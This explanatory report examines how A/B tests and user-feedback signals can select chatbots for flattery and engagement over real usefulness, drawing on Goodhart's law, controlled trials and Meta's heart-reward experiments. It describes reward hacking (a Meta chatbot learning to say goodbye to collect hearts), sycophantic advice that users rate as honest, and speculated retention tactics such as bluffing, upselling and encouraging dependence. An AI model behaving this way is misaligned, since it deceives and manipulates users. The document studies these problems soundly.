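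*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states the same result for reward models. Selecting for a higher proxy score raises both the true reward and the noise, in proportion to their variances. Under this variance model, more selection always improves quality, though inefficiently. But in the paper's experiments, the true reward did not keep rising with the proxy, so the variance model must leave out something that affected the results.

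Changes that please users may also tend to make answers less accurate. Suppose that, as a result, Q and P have a correlation of −0.6, with the same standard deviations as before. A candidate that scores 4 units above average now has an expected quality 0.3 units below average. With these standard deviations, higher scores predict lower quality at any correlation below −0.5. However, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that if Q and P are both normal and Q varies more than P, selecting on the score improves quality whatever the correlation.

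The pleasing part, P, may instead have heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution. An extremely high score then nearly always comes from an extreme value of P, and the winner's expected quality falls as the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that in such cases the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated at high scores, so a company would do better to stop selecting before it reached them. A candidate that happened to collect votes through some trick unrelated to its answers would produce a tail like this.

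All of these are versions of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four mechanisms. In the "regressional" mechanism, selecting for a high score selects for noise as well as quality. In the "extremal" mechanism, a relationship that holds for ordinary candidates fails for extreme ones. The "causal" mechanism applies when a company raises the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal, for instance by making the thumbs-up button bigger. In the "adversarial" mechanism, a person or model has learned to game the measure.

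*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of that list, objects that the regressional case isn't Goodhart's law, because the relationship between proxy and goal doesn't break down. In that case the highest scorer is still the best bet, and the company's only mistake would be to expect too much of it. In the flattering-chatbot example, the highest scorer was the wrong choice because the meaning of a vote changed between the arms.

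### The winner's score is too high

Selection also distorts the estimate of how much the winner improved the metric itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that even when the estimate for each option is unbiased, the estimate for the option picked because it scored highest can be biased. Researchers who run A/B tests call this the winner's curse.

In the test of return visits described earlier, the difference between arms had a standard error of about 0.155 percentage points. If a company runs 20 such tests on 20 candidates that have no real effect, each with its own control arm, the best candidate will still show a gain of 0.29 percentage points on average. There is also a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better than the current model.

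Repeating the test on new users solves this part of the problem, because the winner's luck won't carry over, but it doesn't address P. If users voted for a model because it was charming, new users will do the same in the second test, and the company will have confirmed a real gain in votes that is mostly not a gain in quality. The same two kinds of inflation arise when a company enters many private variants in a public ranking and publishes only the best.

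In principle, the company could correct for P by multiplying the winner's lead by the fraction in the formula. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional mechanism apparently the easiest to beat for this reason, though it adds that the calculation is often infeasible. To know the fraction, the company would have to know how much quality varies among its candidates, which it can learn only by measuring quality. If the same fraction applies to every candidate, the highest scorer stays on top, so the correction would not change the company's choice.

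### Releasing only what raises retention

Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, argues that A/B testing optimises chatbots for retention even if nobody trains them for it. Companies change their products constantly. Paleka counted five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025 and 92 changes to the coding assistant Claude Code. Even an update meant to alter one behaviour can alter others. If a company releases only the updates that keep retention up, its product will accumulate changes that bring users back, for whatever reason.

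Making a model more helpful would raise retention, but Paleka thinks there are easier ways to raise it. A chatbot could agree with users and leave their misconceptions uncorrected. It could end every answer with a suggested follow-up question, even when it had answered in full, or avoid admitting ignorance so that users don't try a competitor. It could encourage users to treat it as a companion. When a user needed a paid feature, it could recommend an upgrade instead of a rival's free version. Paleka also speculates that a tutor selected for retention might teach less in each session so that students return more often.

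Paleka predicts that a retention test would favour the behaviours on this list, but offers no measurements. Some of them could reduce retention, since a user who catches a chatbot bluffing may leave sooner than one whose chatbot admitted it didn't know. Paleka also infers, without internal documents, that retention is probably the main metric. The press reports about GPT-4o make that plausible for OpenAI in early 2025, but companies weigh other measures too, and a guardrail metric for accuracy would block some of the listed behaviours.

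Paleka concedes that A/B tests put only weak pressure on models. Each proposed update gets a yes or a no, which is at most one bit of information, and Paleka did not expect such tests to have played a major role in shaping models so far. Picking the best of 20 candidates provides about 4.3 bits, but training on users' reactions draws on far more ratings. Training also uses the score to determine how the model changes, whereas an A/B test only accepts or rejects changes that people made for other reasons, unless those people start to imitate earlier winners.

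Even weak selection can add up over many tests. Suppose a team proposes 100 small changes, whose effects on quality and on pleasing users are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 2, as before. It releases every change that scores above zero, and the effects accumulate. On average, the product gains 18 units in quality and 71 in how much it pleases users. Releasing all 100 changes untested would have gained nothing on average, so the tests were worth running. But the product has also become far more ingratiating, and no single test would have shown this, because each compared the new version only with the one before it. To detect the drift, the company would have to compare the current product with the version from 100 changes ago, or with a fixed standard. These totals also hold only if being ingratiating never interferes with accuracy, which becomes less plausible as the product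 becomes more ingratiating.

Paleka expected the pressure to grow. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, and put Statsig's founder in charge of technology for OpenAI's applications. Paleka imagined a product in which software constantly tests new system prompts, features and fine-tuned models on subsets of users and keeps whatever does well. People would then propose and review a smaller share of the changes, and the number of tests would no longer depend on how many ideas a team could produce.

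Automatic releases can also hide harmful changes, a problem Schultzberg studied in a simulation. An imaginary company uses an offline evaluation to score 150 proposed changes in each round. It automatically releases those with very high scores, drops those with very low ones and runs A/B tests on the rest. The rule is meant to keep harmful changes below 10% of automatic releases, and at first only about 6% are harmful. From the seventh round, some changes begin to raise the score without helping users, and beyond a certain point higher scores go with worse results. The company still automatically releases about 19 changes a round, but 31% of them are now harmful.

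The company rarely notices the problem, because it is concentrated in the changes with the highest scores, which the company releases automatically without measuring their results. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulated runs. When the company instead A/B tested a random 40% of its automatic releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after the problem began.

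The exact figures depend on Schultzberg's assumptions, but a company that decides which updates to release using only thumbs ratings or retention is in a worse position than the simulated company, because it never measures performance and so has no results to monitor. It could run an equivalent of Schultzberg's audit by picking some releases at random and having people grade the answers or follow up on what users did with them. The choice has to be random because staff who audit only suspicious releases will miss the kinds of failure they don't suspect.

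### When retention tracks usefulness

People generally stop using a product they find useless, and they can often tell better than the company whether it helped. If users can see the results and switch easily to a rival, a company that wants to keep them has to serve them well.

In *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, Ma (2024) makes a version of this argument with a mathematical model of a recommendation service. New users arrive in each period, receive recommendations of quality q, and then stay or leave. They leave with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q and e lie between 0 and 1 and e is the user's loyalty, which the service can't observe. Eventually arrivals balance departures. Ma proves that at that point a new algorithm has more users than the old one if and only if its average quality is higher, so under these assumptions the company never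 has to choose between quality and retention in the long run.

A short A/B test can still favour an algorithm that does worse in the long run. In one of Ma's examples, the old algorithm gives one group of users a quality of 75% and another group 25%. The new algorithm raises the poorly served group to about 44% and lowers the well-served group to about 70%. Ma's formulas imply that a one-period test would show average quality rising from 62.5% to 63.7%, and the share of users who leave falling from 14.1% to 13.6%. Yet if the company released the new algorithm, the user base would eventually shrink by 3.5% and average quality would settle at 61.1%.

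The test misleads because it measures the mix of users that the old algorithm built up. Well-served users stay for a long time, so if they start leaving slightly faster, the company eventually loses many of them, but only after the test has ended. This can happen without any flattery by the product or mistake by users. Retention over the first few days may not be a sound measure of usefulness, even where retention over years is.

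Ma's long-run result also depends heavily on defining "quality" as how attractive users find the recommendations. Ma assumes that users fully observe this quality at the end of each period, and that the service affects whether they leave only through it. A flattering chatbot could have high quality in this sense. The theorem therefore supports retention as a measure of performance only for products whose users are attracted by good work and can recognise it.

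Feedback metrics track performance much better for some uses of AI than for others. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula will see whether the total is right, but someone who asks whether to sign a lease may not learn for years that the advice was bad, and even then may blame the landlord. Users who want comfort may return because a chatbot agrees with them, and competition won't correct this if rival chatbots agree with them too. Switching is also harder for an employee whose company chose the assistant, or for someone whose chatbot remembers two years of conversations.

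Both numerical examples show how much difference visible results could make. In the thumbs test, flattery added 1.175 points to the vote rate, while a five-point fall in accuracy removed only 0.1, because correct answers earned votes just 2 points more often than wrong ones. For the fall in accuracy to outweigh the flattery, that gap would have to exceed 23.5 points. A gap that large is impossible when only a few per cent of answers get any vote, but it is possible for a measure such as whether a programmer keeps the suggested code. In the selection example, if quality had a standard deviation of 2 and pleasing had a standard deviation of 1, quality would account for 80% of the winner's lead instead of 20%.

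Which of these cases applies depends on the company's product and the changes it is testing. The company can't tell from votes or return visits alone. Finding out requires recording both users' reactions and their actual results in the same experiment.

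## Trials that record both users' opinions and their results

Some randomised trials record both what people think of an AI's help and what they achieve with it. Most are far smaller than a company's A/B test, and their participants are usually students or paid volunteers.

Researchers ask for opinions in two ways. They may ask each participant to rate the product or their own work, then compare the average ratings between arms, as a company does in an A/B test. Or they may ask participants how much the AI helped, which requires them to imagine how they would have done without it. People can answer one of these questions accurately and the other inaccurately.

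### Ratings that follow a product's reputation

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 American workers through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each participant read a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, then worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. For 54 participants, the page described the model they were about to use. For another 54, it described a stronger model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5. For the remaining 54, it described a weaker model from the same family.

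Everyone then did three tasks with the model. They wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture, drafted a message applying for a sales job, and turned strings of letters such as YOLD into funny phrases. The best entry in each task won $10. GPT-5 graded the work from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. Participants rated the model's intelligence, usefulness and ease of use before they started and again at the end.

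Before using their model, participants who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. The two groups' averages for usefulness and ease of use were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. The gap narrowed as participants worked but did not fully close, even though those given inflated descriptions had weaker models on average.

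Each step up in the model's actual tier raised the grade of people's work by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the described tier raised it by 0.14, which is not statistically significant. The implied confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to +0.4, so the description may still have had some effect.

Morabito and colleagues also argue that performance was unrelated to changes in people's ratings, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlations between participants' grades and the changes in their ratings from start to finish were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence. Someone who expected a good model and got one could do excellent work without changing their rating. GPT-5's grades were also noisy enough to hide a real relationship. Their correlation with the average of three human graders was 0.30 overall and only 0.16 for the funny phrases. Participants' opinions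 of whether the model had met their expectations predicted the changes much better, with correlations of about 0.5.

This problem is worse in comparisons between named products than in most A/B tests. Users in an A/B test usually don't know which version they have, so the product's reputation raises or lowers ratings in both arms alike. Reputation can still distort the result if the company announces the new model or shows its name only to the test arm.

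A misleading label doesn't always affect ratings after use. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants did a pointing task with and without a sham AI they believed was helping them. They expected to do better with it, but afterwards they rated their performance about the same in every condition. People can probably judge how quickly they hit a target more easily than how funny a phrase is.

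### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Users who ask for advice about a quarrel also have little to check the answer against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. All participants then rated the reply and its source, how far they had been in the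 right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in each experiment, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the source's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
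| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

None of the confidence intervals includes zero. In the live chats, the interval for quality runs from 0.27 to 0.66, and the interval for willingness to repair runs from −0.75 to −0.22. The sycophantic version would have won all three times in an A/B test judged on ratings or intention to return.

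Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many apparently mistook flattery for sound advice. If so, a company could not solve the problem by asking users to rate honesty instead of quality.

In the experiment that varied the source, some participants were told that a person had written the reply, although AI had written all of them. Replies with the human label scored 0.64 points higher for quality, but the label had no significant effect on how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. As with the landing pages, the description affected people's opinions of the help but had no detectable effect on its results.

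The trial measured participants' willingness to repair, but nobody followed them to see whether they later apologised. The messages they wrote to the other person come a little closer to measuring behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

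Less willingness to apologise may also not always be a worse result. Outside readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to hold their ground. We can't tell from the average effect how many of the people who held back should have apologised.

The experiments also had no neutral arm. Replies either endorsed the user or disapproved, so the higher ratings could come from users liking praise, disliking criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. A company that compared a flattering chatbot with a tactful but candid one might therefore find a smaller difference in ratings than they did.

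### Developers who misjudged their speed

Programmers can check whether their code works, but they can't check how long the same job would have taken with different tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, tested how well developers could judge this (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

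Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI. When developers could use it, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading tools in the first half of 2025.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but even the lower end is far from a 20% saving.

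The trial shows that experienced professionals can use AI for many hours and still be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down. It did not compare two assistants, so it does not show that these developers would have preferred a slower assistant to a faster one in an A/B test. They were also estimating the AI's effect, which is harder than rating a tool.

METR measured the slowdown in early 2025. That August, it began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the original trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

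METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people who expected to lose time. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and then struggled to report how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

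Some evidence suggests that developers know which tasks AI helps with, even if they misjudge how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The difference could easily be noise, since METR's own estimates were too imprecise to rule out no speedup.

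Developers' estimates may also depend on what they have heard about such estimates. In a May survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown during a period that included that month, but they studied different people and a different question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind.

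### Better practice, worse exams

A product can also improve the work that users do with it while leaving them worse off later. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two mathematics tutors on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The experiment used GPT-4 in autumn 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a test of what models can do.

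*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher explained a topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, the control group used textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions so that it wouldn't make them up.

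In practice, students scored 48% higher than the control group with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group, but the GPT Base group scored 17% lower. Most GPT Base users had simply asked for the answer, which was correct only 51% of the time.

Students did not notice these effects. Those with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they had. Practice scores, which measure graded work instead of opinion, would also have misled a company, because a correct answer is a poor sign of learning if the chatbot supplied it.

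But the students' ratings of their own performance seem to have ranked the two tutors correctly. Relative to the control group, students who used GPT Tutor rated their performance higher than those who used GPT Base, and they also did better on the exam. A company that ran an A/B test of one tutor against the other might therefore have picked the better one but wrongly concluded that it beat a textbook.

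Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than earlier ones, but copying a correct answer still doesn't teach a student the method. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI. Other trials have found the opposite, so the harm isn't inevitable.

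### Trials in which opinion and results agreed

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI helped students learn, and that those who had used it judged the size of the benefit fairly well. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. All then took a test without help, and nearly all took another about a week later.

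On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. A week later the advantage was 5.1 points. After that second test, students estimated how many questions they would have got right in the other group. Those who had been allowed AI thought it had added 3.8 points, close to the measured effect, while those without it thought it would have added 25.2 points, about five times the measured effect. The kinds of students who gained most also tended to believe they had gained most.

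Using the tool made students' estimates more realistic, but it had not done so for METR's developers. The test may explain the difference, because the students had just found out how much they could remember, whereas developers don't find out in their daily work how long a task would have taken without AI. But an average can be close to the truth even if individual guesses are poor, and students in both arms underestimated their raw scores by about 14 points.

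Just before the first test, students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. An A/B test would compare the average ratings in the two arms, which differed by only 0.02 points, so a company relying on that rating would have missed a real improvement. Enjoyment was 13% higher in the arm with AI and would have been a better guide here.

The essay results also show that better finished work may not mean lasting benefit. Students who had ChatGPT write for them produced essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's. A week later, when they wrote unaided, their advantage was only 0.02 standard deviations. Students who used ChatGPT mainly to explain ideas kept more of their gains, but they had chosen to use it that way, so other differences between the students may explain the result.

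Opinion and results also rose together in a board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026). The 111 players who had advice from an AI finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the 100 who played without it. They also rated their own performance higher, at 3.14 against 2.01. Players' ratings correlated with their scores both among those with AI (0.41) and among those without (0.43), so people were judging how well they had played and not just reacting to having an assistant.

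Those ratings covered only the game that had just ended. When everyone played without AI, the players who had used it had no reliable advantage. Those who had scored highest with its help tended to score lower on their own (correlation −0.31). A rating taken after the first game would have described that game accurately but would have been of little use for predicting what players had learned.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) comes closer to a company's choice between two versions of a product, because it compared three versions of an assistant that offers help unprompted. The first adapted its help to a model of the user, the second adapted it at random, and the third went against the model. Participants were 62% accurate with the first version, 55% with the second and 51% with the third. They also rated their own performance significantly higher with the first version than with either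 of the others, so a company relying on their ratings would have chosen the right version.

*An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026) reports a trial of software for exploring a digital model of a building. With the assistant, participants answered six questions with 84% accuracy, compared with 71% in the comparison condition. They also rated usability higher (74.1 out of 100 against 66.9) and mental workload lower (24.7 against 40.4). The trial only suggests that users' opinions and results agree, because the interval for the gain in accuracy just includes zero.

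In a smaller trial, *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators extracted information from the plans for medical trials. They were faster and more accurate with AI, and most of the 12 who completed a survey found it helpful and preferred it to working by hand.

Results in university courses have been mixed. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes an earlier randomised trial in which physics students learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an active class, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated. Rojas (2025) compared course sections and found that students with structured access to AI rated their course more highly but did no better in exams.

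Many of these trials are weak tests of users' judgement, because the AI made the work both easier and better. Someone who simply liked having help would give the same ratings as someone who had noticed the improvement. A trial is a harder test when the AI is pleasant but harmful, as with the sycophantic advice, or useful but frustrating. The board game trial is better evidence than most, because players' ratings tracked their scores within each arm.

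### What users can check when they rate

The trials fit together better when tasks are sorted by what the user can check at the moment of rating.

| What the user can check | Example | How opinion compared with the result |
|---|---|---|
| The result, against a clear standard | Score in a board game | Ratings rose with scores |
| The result, but with no agreed standard | Funny phrases | A false description changed ratings of the model but had no clear effect on the work |
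| The work, but not how it would have gone without AI | Time saved on a coding task | Developers mistook a slowdown for a speedup |
| Finished practice, but not lasting skill | Learning mathematics with a chatbot | Students did not notice that they had learned less |
| Only the advice itself | A quarrel with a friend | People preferred advice that made them less willing to make amends |

The same task can belong in different rows depending on the question. A programmer can reliably say whether a program runs, but is much less reliable about how many hours the assistant saved. An A/B test makes such guesses unnecessary, so a company that wants to measure speed should record how long tasks take in each arm.

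Timing matters as well. A student who can't judge a tutor after a practice session may be able to after an exam.

This sorting is an interpretation made after the fact. The trials differ in their participants, questions and models as well as in what people could check, and even students who were about to take a test did not report a real gain in their knowledge. A more direct test would randomly assign people a flattering or a plain-spoken assistant for the same problems, then show a random half of them the correct answers before they rate it. If being able to check matters, the flattering assistant should lose much of its ratings advantage among people who see the answers.

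General-purpose chatbots receive all these kinds of requests, and an overall thumbs-up rate mixes them together. Companies could instead report lift separately for conversations in which users can test the answer, such as those about code or spreadsheets, and for those in which they can't. If a new version gains votes only when users can't check the answer, the company has good reason to grade a sample of those answers before release.

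## Meta's live tests of models trained for reactions and engagement

Meta has published two detailed reports on chatbots that it trained for users' reactions or engagement and then tested on the ordinary traffic of released products. The reports give the size of each gain, which OpenAI did not publish for its April update to GPT-4o. One report also compares otherwise identical models trained with and without the user signal, a comparison OpenAI has not published either. Neither report records whether the people in the live tests got correct answers or lasting benefit.

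### Predicting which messages get a heart

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to earn more hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. People leave them mostly in friendly chats and on messages that give recommendations or help with personal writing, and often use them to end a conversation warmly.

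Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose heart ratio on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in days 8 to 14, compared with 5% for thumbs-up votes. This is weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction, because friendly people may both leave more hearts and come back more often. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a rise on the scale of Meta's later experiment, from 0.1% to 0.128%, would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, assuming the ratio means hearts per message.

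The reward model started from a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model. Han and colleagues trained it on a million responses, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label for whether the user had left a heart. Because hearts are rare, they over-sampled responses with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. They tested the model on 5,000 later conversations. When given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

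They also used it to score ten earlier chat models, none trained for hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in Meta's live A/B tests of those models. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but the correlation is strong even at the low end.

Meta could therefore forecast hearts without a live test. But the 0.95 correlation is between predicted and actual hearts, so it doesn't establish that models with more hearts did their job better. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for tone or style. It also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely respond positively to them. Han and colleagues recommend using its score to approve releases only alongside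 separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

### The same model with three different weights

For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward model, based on expert annotators' choices between paired answers, with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model with a weight of 0.3. The heart model had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. During training, each version wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

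Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and counted the hearts on at least a million prompts in each arm.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lift in heart rate (live) | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score (offline) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts (offline) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

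Training for heart reactions led users to leave more of them. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length stayed within 2% of the baseline. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues describe the falls as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero, and differences between scores are easier to interpret. The helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives an answer that scores d points higher than another a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of being preferred. By this formula, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time (a gap of 0.25 points) and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time (a gap of 0.07). These figures are rough because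 they treat the average gap as if it applied to every prompt.

Hearts and helpfulness may not conflict, since Han and colleagues found them generally positively correlated. They attribute the loss to a limited training budget, where more effort on hearts leaves less for everything else. Adding the heart model cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 64% in the moderate version and 54% in the aggressive one. A fourth version with the same extra weight on a neutral goal would have shown how much of the loss came from this dilution and how much from training for hearts.

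### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, probably because people often leave hearts when a conversation is ending. The reward model learned this correlation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version replied to each message with a goodbye.

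Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and report seeing it only in the aggressive version. Their figures suggest that the moderate version did it too, since it used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. In one of their sample conversations comparing those two versions, a user greets the chatbot, and in the reply that scores higher for hearts, the chatbot says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day.

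Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some of the dropped questions were probably not useful, since Han and colleagues give the example "How can I help you further?" But a chatbot that has learned to avoid questions may also fail to ask what the user meant.

The word "bye" accounts for little of the lift in hearts. If messages containing it still earned twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the overall rate of hearts, which rose 28%. The rest must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone or other kinds of farewell. Banning the word would therefore have removed the most visible change but kept nearly all of the lift.

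Shorter conversations could also raise the number of hearts per prompt, the rate Meta measured, even if people left no more hearts. If people leave one heart per conversation and conversations become 22% shorter, the rate rises by 28%. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem on Microsoft's MSN home page. When Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the page, clicks rose by 74% but displays rose by 200%, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. The paper recommends reporting the numerator and denominator of such a ratio separately. Han and colleagues do not give hearts per user or messages per user, so shorter conversations could explain some of the lift.

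A farewell may also give people an occasion to express satisfaction they would otherwise have kept to themselves. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019), a Google study of optional surveys, warns that sentiment comparisons can be biased even under full randomisation if the new version changes who responds.

### Whether chance could explain the lifts

With a million prompts in each arm, the published rates imply about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The smaller lift therefore rests on 97 extra hearts. Dividing each difference in rates by its standard error gives a z-score, which must exceed 1.96 to be statistically significant at the usual level. For the moderate version this is

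z = (0.001097 − 0.001000) / 0.0000458 ≈ 2.12

and for the aggressive version it is about 5.9.

These calculations treat each prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users, and one user can leave several hearts. As in the Google Labs test, ignoring this makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the correction for the simple case in which every user sends the same number of prompts, m. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect,

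1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two prompts from the same user. The z-score shrinks by the square root of this factor.

The smaller lift stops being significant once the design effect passes 1.17, because (2.12/1.96)² is about 1.17. If users sent ten prompts each and ρ were 0.02, the design effect would be 1.18. ρ could easily be that high. For example, if one user in 20 left hearts on 2% of messages and the others left none, the overall rate would be 0.1%, as in Meta's data, and ρ would be about 0.02.

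Real users also differ greatly in how much they chat, which makes the problem worse. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a study of stroke patients, gives a version of the formula for groups of unequal size. If users send ten prompts on average with a standard deviation of 20, a correlation of only 0.004 is enough to make the smaller lift non-significant.

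The larger lift is much more robust to clustering. It would stay statistically significant up to a design effect of almost 9, which would require a within-user correlation of about 0.88 if every user sent ten prompts. In an invented example by Deng and colleagues with strongly clustered clicks, the true standard error was 1.7 times the one that ignored clustering. If Meta's standard errors were too small by the same factor, the corrected z-scores would be about 1.2 and 3.4.

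Meta could settle this with data it already has. Deng and colleagues recommend treating the rate as one average divided by another, here hearts per user over prompts per user, and estimating its error from the variation between users. Until someone does this, the experiment is good evidence that a heavy weight on hearts raises the heart rate, but only suggestive evidence that a light one does. This matters because Han and colleagues present the light weight as a healthy balance.

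### Training AI characters for engagement

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them for entertainment and company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The second report, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and spring 2025.

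To make each version, Meta collected recent conversations and asked trained annotators which of two replies was more engaging. It trained reward models on the annotators' choices, then used those models to train the next chatbot. To a lesser extent, it also used predictions of users' behaviour, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes, to help pick example replies for the chatbot to imitate. Meta aimed to increase live engagement and used it as the final test, but did not use it directly as the training reward.

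The reward models went out of date quickly. When Nie and colleagues tested them on a newer batch of annotators' choices from live chats, the models picked the preferred reply only 50–55% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. In an A/B test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version instead of older ones raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

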